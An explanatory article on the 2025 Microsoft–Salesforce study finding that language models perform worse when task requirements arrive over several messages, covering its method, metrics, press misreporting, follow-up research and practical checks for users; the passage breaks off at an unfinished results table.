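# Practical advice for chatbot users and builders after the Microsoft–Salesforce study of multi-turn conversations

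## The study and how the press reported it

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. People use them in conversation, but developers have mostly tested them on single questions. A benchmark, a fixed set of test problems with a scoring rule, usually gives the model one complete instruction and grades the one reply. In practice, many people start with an underspecified request, one that leaves out details needed for the right answer, and supply those details in later messages. In May 2025, four researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce compared the two situations in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025). They ran the same tasks both ways on 15 models and found that scores fell by an average of 39% when the details arrived one message at a time. They named the effect "lost in conversation".

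A turn is one message from the user and the model's reply. A conversation is multi-turn if the user sends more than one message before the task is complete. Requests in such conversations are often incomplete. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) revised the paper for ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. In that version, they cite an experiment by Serina Chang and colleagues, who asked annotators to convey a complete task through a chat window. The annotators conveyed all of it only 34% of the time.

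### Cutting tasks into pieces

To compare the two ways of asking, the researchers needed conversations they could grade automatically and repeat thousands of times, so they took tasks with known answers from existing benchmarks. Four of the six kinds of task have answers that are either right or wrong: writing a Python function, turning a question into a database query, writing the API calls (commands to other software) that carry out a request, and solving school arithmetic problems. The other two, captioning a table and summarising about twenty documents with citations, are scored from 0 to 100. The team prepared 90 to 120 instructions for each kind of task.

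They then cut every instruction into shards, each holding one piece of it. In one of the arithmetic problems, a boy called Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour while 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to reach 60. In sharded form, the first message contains only the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 an hour, that he wants 60, and that 2 melt every 15 minutes. The right answer is five hours, since 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt. A model that answers before the message about melting will probably give three hours.

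The language model GPT-4o first split and reworded the instructions. To keep the comparison fair, the first shard had to state the overall goal, the rest had to make sense in any order, and the shards together had to keep all necessary information. The team then checked each task by running it ten times in its original wording, ten times with the shards joined into one message, and ten times with the joined shards shuffled. They dropped any task on which either joined version scored below 80% of the original. Two authors then reviewed every remaining instruction by hand, merging or rewording shards that no real user would plausibly type.

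The main experiment had three conditions. In the full condition, the model received the original instruction in one message. In the concatenated condition, it received all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. In the sharded condition, it received at most one shard per turn. The concatenated condition controls for the rewording. Models kept about 95% of their full-condition score in it, so the rewording explains little of the loss in the sharded condition.

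The conversations were simulated, with no human taking part. For the four right-or-wrong tasks, a small model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user. It could see all the shards, chose the one that best fitted the conversation so far, and rephrased it lightly, so a model that asked a sensible question would tend to get the relevant detail next. Captions and summaries needed no simulated user, because the model had to produce a new version at every turn. GPT-4o-mini also separated attempted answers from clarifying questions, refusals and general discussion, and extracted the answers for grading. When the researchers checked a sample of conversations by hand, they judged about 98% valid.

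The model under test received only the background it needed, such as a database layout or a list of available tools, and no warning that the request would come in parts. The conversation ended when the model gave a correct answer or the shards ran out, and the model's best attempt counted as its score. This rule favours the sharded condition, because a task in five shards allows up to five attempts, while the full condition allows one.

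The 15 models came from eight developers and ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two of them, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were reasoning models, which generate lengthy reasoning before they reply. The researchers ran every model on every instruction ten times in each condition, but left out the summaries for two models whose input limits were too short. This produced more than 200,000 simulated conversations and cost an estimated $5,000.

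### Aptitude and unreliability

The ten repetitions matter because language models choose their words partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Suppose N runs of one instruction produce the scores S₁, S₂, …, S_N. Laban and colleagues compute three quantities from them:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
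- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile of the scores minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is an estimate of how well the model performs on a good run, and unreliability is the gap in performance between a good run and a bad one. The authors calculate both for each instruction, then average each across all instructions.

The researchers use an invented example to show why an average alone is not enough. A model runs ten instructions, ten times each. It scores 90% with full instructions and 60% with sharded ones, but quite different patterns of results could produce that 60%.

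| Case | Results over ten runs of each instruction | P | A | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 9 always right, 1 always wrong | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sharded, aptitude lost | 6 always right, 4 always wrong | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded, reliability lost | 3 right in six runs, 6 right in seven runs, 1 always wrong | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Sharded, some of both lost | 3 always right, 5 right in six runs, 2 always wrong | 60 | 80 | 50 |

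Take the row where only reliability suffers. Three instructions with six successes and six instructions with seven make 60 successes in 100 runs, so P is 60. Each of those nine instructions has some runs at 100 and some at 0, which gives it an aptitude of 100 and an unreliability of 100. The tenth instruction adds zero to both, and the averages come out at 90. In the bottom row eight instructions can reach 100, hence an aptitude of 80, while only five have mixed results, hence an unreliability of 50. (The authors print 60 for that last figure, which does not follow from their own formula.)

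If the model has lost aptitude, four of the ten tasks fail however often the user reruns them, but rerunning helps if it has lost only reliability, because a fresh run then succeeds more than half the time on nine of the ten.

On a right-or-wrong task, an instruction that the model gets right in three runs out of ten has an aptitude of 100, the same as one it gets right every time. A small loss of aptitude therefore means only that the model can still reach the right answer on some runs, not that it usually does.

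### Where the 39% comes from

Every model did worse on every task when the instruction came in shards. To get a single figure, Laban and colleagues divided each model's sharded score on a task by its full score, which gives the share it retained, and averaged those shares over the tasks. The 15 resulting figures average 61%, so the average loss is 39%. GPT-4.1, one of the two strongest models in the study, shows how the sum works:

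| Task | Full | Sharded | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96.6 | 72.6 | 25% |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 46.0 | 51% |
| API calls | 94.7 | 62.9 | 34% |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 28.6 | 48% |
| Arithmetic | 91.7 | 70.7 | 23% |
| Summaries | 26.5 | 13.3 | 50% |
| Mean of the column | 76.2 | 49.0 | 38% |

The 39% is thus an average of relative losses, which gives each task equal weight whatever its starting score. GPT-4.1 lost 24 points on code and only 13 on summaries, but the summary loss counts for twice as much in the average because it was half of the model's starting score.

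The press more widely reported a different result, a fall from 90% to 65%. The paper's introduction gives these figures as average performance without listing the models or tasks behind them. This cannot be the same average drop as the 39%, because a fall from 90 to 65 is a relative drop of only 28%. No model averaged 90 over the six tasks. The highest, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 78 with full instructions and 47 with sharded ones. On the four right-or-wrong tasks alone, GPT-4.1 averaged 94 and 63, which is fairly close to the quoted pair. "90 to 65" is a tolerable rough picture of how a strong model did on tasks with definite answers, but it is not the study's overall result.

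The authors split the loss into two parts. Average aptitude fell from about 76 to 65, a drop of 15%, while average unreliability rose from about 24 points to 50, an increase of 112%. So for a typical instruction in the sharded condition, a good run scored some 50 points higher than a bad one. Unreliability rose most in the strong models, from 14 to 47 for GPT-4.1 and from 13 to 50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B was already unreliable with complete instructions and went from 49 to 56. More capable models were usually more reliable when given complete instructions, but that advantage almost disappeared when the instructions were sharded.

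### What the simulation leaves out

Laban and colleagues describe the experiment as a stress test of models and warn against treating it as a measurement of natural dialogue. The tasks all have a checkable solution, so the results do not cover creative writing or open-ended advice. All the conversations were in English and text only. They also follow a narrow script in which the goal always comes first, each later turn adds a detail, and the model has everything it needs by the end.

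The authors argue that this tidiness makes the measured losses an underestimate. Real users misunderstand terms, leave out requirements, give up in frustration, or want something that cannot be done, and the simulated user did none of this. The scoring rule, which allowed several attempts per conversation, also tends to understate the losses. Laban later told the press that people also change their minds partway through, which would probably cause steeper drops.

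The argument is plausible, but the experiment cannot settle it, and some features of the design bias the results in the opposite direction. The researchers concede that revealing one minimal fact per message is unrealistic and possibly adversarial, but in a side experiment with coarser pieces, performance dropped sharply even with only two shards. They also noticed that the simulated user rarely objected to a wrong answer. A person who reads that Jay needs three hours may well reply that the model left out the melting, and such a correction could rescue some conversations that the simulation scored as failures. Studies with human users would have to show which biases are larger. The simulation does show that delivering the same facts in pieces made the same model do far worse, since the researchers held everything else about the task fixed.

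### From preprint to headlines

The first press coverage appeared within weeks of the preprint. The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds* was out by 28 May 2025, when Library Learning Space (2025) reposted its opening paragraphs. The article describes the sharding method well and passes on the authors' advice to users. However, it reports a fall in accuracy from about 90% to 51%, an arithmetical error that treats a relative loss of 39% as a drop of 39 percentage points.

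Windows Central's *Even Microsoft says that AI chatbots get dumber the longer you talk* brought the story to a much wider public nine months later, crediting a site called NeuroNad for the find. The models it calls "the most advanced" were those the paper had listed the previous spring. The article attributes the fall from 90% to 65% to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by name, although Gemini fell further even on the four right-or-wrong tasks, from 96 to 53. The headline also fits poorly with the body of the article, where the reporter explains that the gap does not mean the models have become dumber and that most of the change is in reliability.

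Other outlets rewrote the story and misreported some of the numbers. On 23 February RBC-Ukraine's *AI chatbots get dumber?* (2026) gave the 15% loss of aptitude as the fall in overall task performance, which was 39%. The Ukrainian site 112.ua ran two versions, both taken from other news sites. Its *Study Finds AI Chatbots Make Twice as Many Errors in Extended Conversations* turned the 112% into a doubling of the error rate, and its *Why AI Chatbots Struggle in Long Conversations* turned it into a 112% surge in unreliable answers. The 112% is actually the growth in the gap between good and bad runs, from about 24 points to about 50. A doubling of errors also does not fit the other numbers in the first article, because a fall from 90% right to 65% right more than triples the errors, from 10% to 35%.

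Nearly all of this coverage shares two misunderstandings. The first concerns the 200,000 conversations, which were tests run between programs. Windows Central wrote that the researchers "analyzed" them, and the rewrites used similar wording, so a reader would naturally picture real customers' chat logs.

The second is about length. The study did not test long conversations, although the headlines blame them and one of the 112.ua articles even reports a "clear correlation" between how long an exchange lasts and how likely an error becomes. Most of the tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 6,000 words of English, and even the summaries stayed below 20,000 tokens. Laban and colleagues state that they were not trying to strain the models' capacity for long text. They varied whether the requirements came together or in pieces. When they tried a translation task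 in which each turn simply added two more sentences to translate, the two models they tested showed no decline. A long chat made up of separate, complete requests therefore differs from the conversations that produced the 39%, and keeping a chat short does not prevent the problem if the second message changes what the first one meant.

The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, published on 28 February 2026, reported new results from Laban's team, which had repeated the test on newer models and found that the loss had shrunk from 39% to 33%. The article explains that the loss comes from splitting information across messages, but its headline again attributes it to chatting "too long". The headline's "up to" also presents 33% as a maximum, although the article compares it with the earlier average of 39%.

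In April the study received one of the field's main honours when ICLR named it one of two Outstanding Papers for 2026, from a longlist of 36. Microsoft's code page for the project, *Lost in Conversation*, lists the prize as a "Best Paper Award". In *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers*, Kamath, Artzi and colleagues (2026) praised the experimental design and pointed to the mismatch between models trained largely on single exchanges and a public that uses them in conversation. The committee had discussed concerns about the age of the models tested, but concluded that the method and findings remained relevant to current models.

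### Who advised what

The authors make two recommendations for ordinary users. The first is to try again if time allows, by starting a new conversation and repeating the same information, because persisting with a conversation that has gone wrong tends not to work. The second is to consolidate before retrying, by gathering every requirement still in force into one self-contained message. The authors suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has told it, then taking the result to a new conversation. They call both steps cumbersome workarounds for something that developers ought to fix.

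The second recommendation is now popularly given as a rule to put all the requirements into the first prompt. The paper advises users to gather their requirements into one prompt only when a conversation is already going wrong. The results do give the stronger rule some support, because the authors conclude from their experiment with coarser shards that giving all the information at once was the only effective way to improve reliability. The Decoder reported that conclusion in 2025 alongside the two recommendations, and its February 2026 article again advised starting afresh from a summary of all requests. The Windows Central story and the rewrites in RBC-Ukraine and 112.ua reported that chatbots deteriorate in conversation but left out the recommendations.

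The warning against relying on chatbots for critical information in long dialogues is not among the study's recommendations. The closest match in the February coverage comes at the end of the Windows Central article, where the reporter calls it a great risk to abandon ordinary search engines for AI tools, because people may assume that the answers are accurate. That advice may be sound, but it is the reporter's inference. None of the study's six tasks required a model to recall or look up a fact about the world, so lower scores on database queries and snowball problems are only indirect evidence of how well a chatbot would answer a medical or legal question.

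## Why models go wrong when requirements arrive in pieces

A sharded conversation contains the same facts as the complete instruction, so the problem must arise during the conversation. Laban and colleagues searched the logs of their main experiment for the cause and found four behaviors associated with low scores. Models answered too early, gave longer answers with each attempt, neglected what the user said in the middle of the conversation, and wrote long replies.

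### Early answers and swelling drafts

A model that has received only the question about Jay's snowball fight cannot work out the answer, but it can guess the missing facts and answer anyway. The researchers grouped conversations by when the model made its first complete attempt. Average scores were higher the later that attempt came, rising from 30.9 in the first fifth of the conversation to 40.5, 51.7, 60.4 and then 64.4 in the last fifth. The comparison covers only code and arithmetic, because on the other four tasks the models usually attempted an answer at the first message.

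All 15 models scored higher when they first attempted an answer in the last fifth of a conversation than when they did so in the first fifth. Laban and colleagues write that later first attempts went with higher scores for every model, but scores did not always rise from one fifth to the next. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 66.4 when it first answered in the fourth fifth and 50.2 when it first answered in the last.

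The researchers' explanation is that a model that answers early fills the gaps with guesses, which stay in the context and conflict with what the user says later. But part of the contrast between early and late answers may come from the simulation's design, because it stops as soon as the model gives a correct answer. If the researchers measured progress in turns actually played, a correct first attempt always fell on the last turn and was counted as "late". The early groups would then contain only conversations whose first attempt had failed.

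An early guess would do little harm if the model dropped it on learning more, but the length of successive answers suggests that models often build on it. The researchers measured only the answer itself, such as the function or the database query, not the surrounding chat. On code, queries and summaries, the first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as the answer to a complete instruction. Later attempts grew steadily longer, a pattern the researchers call answer bloat, and the final ones were 20 to 300% longer than answers in the full and concatenated conditions.

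These averages also mix different tasks. Only an instruction with many shards can lead to an eighth or ninth attempt, and such an instruction probably needs a longer answer anyway. A second comparison is more convincing because it includes only entirely correct answers. Correct functions averaged 850 characters in sharded conversations and 668 in the full condition, while correct queries averaged 129 and 113. Models solved fewer problems in the sharded condition, presumably the easier ones, which should have made these answers shorter. Leftovers from earlier drafts are a reasonable explanation for the extra length.

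### Middle turns and long replies

The summary task shows which messages a model draws on, because the user supplies new documents at every turn and the model has to cite them. In second-turn summaries, citations were split almost evenly between the two batches of documents, at 48% and 49%. By the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to the newest documents and only 8% each to those from turns 2 and 3. An even split would have given each turn about 12%, excluding citations to documents the user never supplied.

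Laban and colleagues compare this "loss-in-middle-turns" to a known weakness with long documents, where models use the beginning and end better than the middle. But in the eighth-turn summaries, the first batch received 13% of citations, hardly more than an even share. The models mostly favoured the latest message, and this tendency was weaker in the more capable ones. Citations to documents are also only indirect evidence of how models handle requirements. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark for long dialogues, offers more direct evidence, since the models tested lost track of inconspicuous constraints as a dialogue went on.

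The comparison of reply lengths was the best controlled of the four because it compared each model with itself on the same instruction. Each model had run each instruction ten times, so the researchers could rank the ten runs by average reply length and divide them into five pairs.

| Task | Shortest replies | Middle | Longest replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 55.3 | 48.9 | 42.5 |
| Arithmetic | 62.9 | 62.1 | 56.1 |
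| Database queries | 43.8 | 37.3 | 31.3 |
| API calls | 41.5 | 54.2 | 50.8 |
| Table captions | 25.0 | 24.0 | 21.8 |
| Summaries | 15.4 | 13.5 | 10.3 |

On five of the six tasks, the conversations with the shortest replies scored 12 to 50% higher than those with the longest. On the API-call task, the conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest, and "LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" gives no reason for the exception. Across all six tasks, average scores were nearly the same in the three groups with the shortest replies (40.7, 40.8 and 40.1) and lower in the two groups with the longest (38.6 and 35.6).

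"LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation" suggests that longer replies may contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. But a reply that attempts a full solution is also longer than one that asks a single question, so the length comparison may partly repeat the comparison between early and late answers.

### Replaying conversations without the model's replies

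All four patterns are correlations. An unlucky first guess could cause both a long, bloated conversation and a wrong answer, even if the length and bloat did no harm themselves. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) instead attributes the failures to a gap between what users mean and what models infer. Most of the Microsoft–Salesforce study's explanation depends on the claim that the model's own earlier replies, the assistant history, lead it astray. Researchers can test this by removing those replies and keeping the user's messages, which should raise scores if the claim is right.

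In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) reran the study's 103 arithmetic problems with each of the model's earlier replies replaced by a short placeholder, and accuracy partly recovered. In the problems that the models now got right, they found faults in the old replies. In one case, the model had invented a detail early on and carried it through several turns to a wrong answer. In another, flawed reasoning had led it to conclude that the problem was impossible.

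In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test covering all six tasks. They took finished sharded conversations from five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. They left the user's messages unchanged, replaced every reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. They graded only this final answer, whereas the original study counted the best attempt in the conversation.

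Wiping the assistant history raised the average score across 2,973 conversations from .550 to .577 on a scale from 0 to 1, a gain of .027. The difference between the full and sharded conditions in the same experiment averaged about .186 over the five models, so the wipe recovered only about a seventh of the loss.

The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly cancel out. On the right-or-wrong tasks, replacing the history turned 303 of 595 failed conversations into successes and 195 of 1,329 successful ones into failures. Scores rose by .223 on API calls but fell by .133 on code, and DeepSeek V3.2's overall score fell by .149. Wiping the history may have hurt code because an earlier draft of a function is often useful.

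Scores on API calls improved for all five models, even though this was the only task in the original study where the longest replies scored higher than the shortest. A correlation between reply length and score is evidently a poor guide to whether the replies do harm.

### Ruling out length and luck

Replacing a reply with one word also shortens the context, which might by itself explain the gain. Li and colleagues therefore ran a second version in which they repeated "Acknowledged" until it had as many words as the reply it replaced. On the 264 conversations they could compare in all conditions, the short replacement raised scores by .069 and the padded one by .068. The gain evidently came mostly from removing the content of the replies, and little of it from shortening the context. The lengths match only roughly, because equal numbers of words can produce quite different numbers of tokens.

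A failed conversation may also succeed on a second run by chance, because a model does not always produce the same text twice, even with the randomness setting at zero. To measure this, the researchers took 40 conversations by Qwen3-14B and had the model rewrite its last reply with the history left intact. The short replacement scored .358 higher than this rerun, and the padded one scored .367 higher. These gains are far larger than the .027 because they come from conversations in which a small model had already done badly. They show that, for this model, removing the history helped more than rerunning the last reply.

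Li and colleagues then replaced one earlier reply at a time with "Acknowledged", let the model regenerate everything after it in response to the recorded user messages, and compared the final score with the original. They did this for each earlier reply in 237 conversations, which gave 1,440 usable replays. In 151 of the conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the result. Two-thirds of those 151 had more than one reply whose replacement helped.

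That figure seems inconsistent with an average gain of .027 because the 237 conversations were not typical. The researchers drew them from 977 in which the model had clearly done worse with shards than with the complete instruction. On the right-or-wrong tasks, this meant every selected conversation had ended in failure, so a replacement could not lower the score. The experiment could detect harm only on captions and summaries.

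Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If, for example, one replay in ten succeeded by luck, six replays would include at least one success in about 47% of conversations (1 − 0.9⁶), even if no reply had done harm. The researchers compared single replacements with plain regeneration, but only on the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, where the replacements scored .085 higher on average. Of the 219 replays, 57 did better than their unedited counterparts, 35 did worse and 127 did the same.

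The 63.7% therefore doesn't estimate how many ordinary conversations contain a harmful reply, and it isn't a clean estimate even for conversations that have gone wrong. The averages for single replies are more modest, with about 32% of replacements helping, 58% changing nothing and 11% making things worse. When the researchers repeated the most influential replacement in each of 60 conversations, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

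There was also no simple rule for finding the harmful replies. Replacing earlier ones helped slightly more often, but the number of turns between a reply and the end of the conversation had almost no bearing on the effect of replacing it. A user who deletes only the most recent reply may well leave the harmful one in place.

### The same carry-over in real chats

The replay experiments used the study's artificial conversations. Huang and colleagues also took real conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-5.2 write new replies to the recorded messages. A second model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then checked the new replies for faults carried over from earlier ones. It flagged 104 of 729 replies, about 14%, in 59 of the 150 conversations. The most common fault was sticking to the content or style of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Others included reusing faulty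 code and repeating an invented fact.

In one example, a user asked for code using one algorithm for visualizing complicated data, then a few messages later asked for a different algorithm instead. When the model could see its earlier reply, it copied over a setting that belonged to the first algorithm and introduced a bug. Without that reply, its code was correct.

The researchers then replaced all earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and ran the flagged cases again. All 96 cases in the three most common categories disappeared. This is limited evidence, because a model cannot repeat a false fact from a reply that has been removed, and the researchers did not check how many cases would have disappeared if they had rerun them with the original replies. Still, like the padded-reply test of Li and colleagues, the result suggests that the problem comes from the content of the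 history rather than its length.

The researchers had selected conversations originally held with GPT-4 models, so GPT-5.2 had not written most of the earlier replies in these chats. Yet when they filled the history with random text, GPT-5.2 in one case apologised for "my earlier replies". A model can apparently build on text in its side of the conversation even when it did not write that text.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

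A wrong reply can do damage even when it contains no assumption about what the user wants. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, showed this with a bookkeeping task that leaves nothing to interpret. The model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names a word, and the model has to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the result:

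New total = previous total + number for the word

The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. An earlier mistake therefore did not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell as the conversation went on.

A model's accuracy could decline over a long conversation because of the length itself or because of the mistakes accumulating in it. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. If the history contained no errors, any decline by turn 100 had to come from length. Small models did decline, but models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) stayed almost perfect. When the researchers added errors to the history, accuracy at turn 100 dropped even in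 the largest models, and it dropped further as they added more errors.

A model tends to make more mistakes as its own wrong answers build up in the conversation, an effect called self-conditioning. One suggested explanation is that developers train language models largely to continue a text in the most likely way, and a transcript full of wrong answers most likely continues with another one. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar decline with wrong answers picked at random, and the decline was also steeper when there were more of them.

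With their reasoning mode switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for getting a task right, may weaken the tendency to simply continue the text. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn more independently, and the researchers saw no references to earlier answers in the reasoning they inspected. Telling the models to check previous answers was much less effective than switching on reasoning. It brought almost no improvement in the reasoning models, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

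### Why reasoning did not rescue o3 and DeepSeek-R1

The two reasoning models in the original study did not cope much better than the rest, though this evidence suggests they should have. In the sharded condition, o3 kept 64% of its full-condition score and DeepSeek-R1 kept 61%, while the average for all 15 models was 61%. When o3 first answered in the opening fifth of a conversation, it scored 21.0, lower than most of the other models.

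The difference between the tasks probably explains this. In the bookkeeping task, the dictionary and all the words so far are in the context, so a model can recompute the total without using its old answers. In a sharded conversation, the early turns lack facts that reasoning can't supply, so the model would do better to ask or wait. Reasoning does not seem to make it do so. In the part of *Hy-MultiTurn* that tests whether models act before the conditions for acting are met, switching on the thinking mode brought only small gains.

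Laban and colleagues suggest that models also go wrong because longer replies leave more room for assumptions. Replies from their two reasoning models were on average 33% longer than those from the other models. With only two reasoning models in the comparison, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

Earlier errors can also affect reasoning models. *Contextual Drag* (2026) tested them on problems with a failed attempt in the context, and their new solutions tended to repeat errors of a similar structure, even when the attempt was labelled incorrect. Other researchers call a similar effect "contextual inertia" and try to train it away. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, got worse as it repeatedly revised its own work. The immunity of the Qwen3 models may therefore depend on how easily a task lets them restart their calculation, since a half-finished program or a disputed line of reasoning is harder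 to set aside than an old total.

### Very long inputs are a different problem

Language models also lose accuracy when their input becomes very long, even if it contains no mistakes and the user has stated everything clearly. This is often called context rot. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested it on 18 models by keeping simple tasks the same and adding more text around them. In one experiment, the models answered questions about a past chat using either the whole history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did markedly better with the short version. Letting the models think before answering improved results with both versions, but a gap remained.

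Extra text can lower a model's performance even when it doesn't hide the relevant facts. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that the performance of five models on mathematics, question answering and code fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, although the models could retrieve all the information they needed. Performance also fell when the researchers placed that information immediately before the question.

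Context rot is unlikely to explain the 39% average loss in the original study, because most of its conversations were short. The bookkeeping experiment also shows that the two problems are distinct, because larger models largely overcame the effect of length over 100 turns but remained susceptible to their own errors. Both problems can occur in a real conversation, such as when a programmer spends an afternoon correcting one model's code in a single chat.

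The remedies overlap only in part. Cutting irrelevant text helps against context rot, even when the text is accurate. Having the model recite the relevant evidence before it solves the problem can also help, and this turned a long task into a short one in the tests reported in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. Neither step is enough when a conversation has gone wrong because the requirements arrived in pieces. The user then needs to bring the requirements together and remove the model's wrong guesses, since a recital that includes those guesses would carry the mistake forward.

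## Which tasks and models are affected

People use chatbots for much more than the six kinds of task in the original study, and some requests come to no harm when the details arrive piecemeal. Laban and colleagues suggest that three properties put a task at risk:

- The model has to produce new content, such as a program or a plan. Picking an option or finding a passage in a text is safer.
- The task has several explicit requirements, enough to fill at least three shards.
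- Each new requirement changes the whole answer, so the model can't just add a piece to what it has already written.

The researchers offer these conditions as a hypothesis, and some have better evidence than others. The evidence is strongest for the condition that new information has to change the whole answer, because the researchers also tested a task in which it doesn't.

### The translation test

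GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated ten-sentence documents from German into English. In the sharded condition, the user supplied two more sentences at each turn, and the model had to translate everything it had received so far. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how closely the wording matches a human translation.

When translating a document, GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 with the whole document in one message and 42.1 with the document in pieces. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with the whole document and 40.9 with the pieces. The models could translate each piece separately and never had to undo earlier work, because a correct translation of the third sentence generally stays correct whatever the ninth sentence contains.

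BLEU is a coarse measure and could miss a term that the model translated in two different ways. The translation test also differs from the main experiment in that the model always had what it needed to translate the sentences in front of it, so it had no reason to guess. The test shows that several turns do no harm by themselves, but it can't separate the harm done by guessing from the harm done by having to rework an answer.

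### How firm the other two conditions are

The number of requirements matters more than the number of messages. In a side experiment, Laban and colleagues took 31 instructions with eight details each and delivered them in one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability, the gap between its good and bad runs, was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. The researchers conclude that the size of the pieces makes little difference, though GPT-4o's unreliability clearly kept growing. They also note that these instructions were more complex than most in the study, which typically had three to five details. A simple request split in two may therefore lose less reliability.

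The condition about new content is the weakest. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, gave 17 models clinical questions and presented the possible answers in sequence. The models only had to choose an answer or decline to choose, yet accuracy and the ability to resist wrong suggestions fell by an average of up to 30%. This isn't quite the same effect, because suggesting wrong answers does more than split up a question. But *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) also reports losses on question answering when the details of a question arrive over several turns. Questions that call for only a choice or a short answer may therefore be affected too.

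### A short check for users

The conditions translate into three questions that a user can ask before starting:

1. Does the model have to compose or work out something, or only look it up, pick it or convert it?
2. Would a complete request contain three or more requirements?
3. If I mention a requirement late, will the model have to redo what it has already written?

The third question deserves the most weight, given the translation result. Three yeses mean that the task resembles those in the study.

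Planning a dinner party meets all three conditions. Suppose the host asks for a three-course menu, then mentions that one guest is vegan, the oven is broken and the food budget is $80. Each of these facts can rule out dishes the model has already proposed, but the model may still keep a dish from its first draft that needs the oven.

Converting a recipe from cups to grams, one ingredient at a time, does not meet the conditions that make a conversation risky, because the figure for flour stays right whatever the cook asks about sugar, even after twenty messages. But if the cook then says the recipe has to serve twelve people instead of four, every earlier figure has to change, and the conversation becomes risky.

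### What the 2026 reruns found

In February 2026, Laban's team reran the study on models from GPT-5 onward, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, and the average loss shrank from 39% to 33%. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. The Decoder reported these results, citing a post on X, but the team's project page still gives 39% and doesn't mention the rerun.

The improvement may be smaller than those figures suggest. The Decoder says the new test compares the sharded condition with the concatenated one, whereas the original 39% loss compares the sharded condition with the full one. Concatenated scores were already about 5% lower than full scores, so the original loss would be roughly 36% if measured from the concatenated scores. Small losses on Python were also not entirely new. In the original study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code score fell 16%, from 78.0 to 65.6.

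When Li and colleagues repeated the six tasks, they also found smaller losses in newer models. The gap between full and sharded scores was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest score with complete instructions but not the smallest gap, so ordinary benchmarks are a poor guide to how well a model performs in a conversation.

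GPT-4o was tested in both studies. Its gap was 28 points in the original study, 9 more than Li and colleagues measured. That difference is larger than the one between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Luna within a single study. Newer models do seem to lose less, but comparing headline figures from different studies can't show how much less.

Li and colleagues found large drops in score on database queries and API calls for all five models, while drops on code and arithmetic depended heavily on the model. Summary scores changed least, partly because they started low and had few points to lose.

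### Intent-Eval

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations in which users do more than supply missing details. Its benchmark, Intent-Eval, contains 414 of the original study's tasks: 107 database queries, 104 sets of API calls, 103 arithmetic problems and 100 programs. It leaves out captions and summaries. The eight models in the main comparison range from the small Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Intent-Eval scores only the final reply, which is stricter than the original study's rule of counting the best attempt.

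One of the arithmetic problems concerns a chef who buys four bags of onions. Each bag weighs 50 pounds and a pound costs $1.50, so the chef spends $300. In the plain multi-turn version, the user reveals these facts one at a time. The other three versions add two messages from the user after the number of bags has come up:

- **Clarification:** The user asks how the number of bags enters the calculation and why it matters. The answer is still $300.
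- **Rejected change:** The user suggests two bags, then drops the idea. The answer is still $300.
- **Accepted change:** The user suggests two bags and confirms the change. The answer is now $150.

The user then supplies the remaining facts. These are the average percentages of correct answers over the eight models:

| Task | One message | Spread over turns | With clarification | With accepted change | With rejected change |
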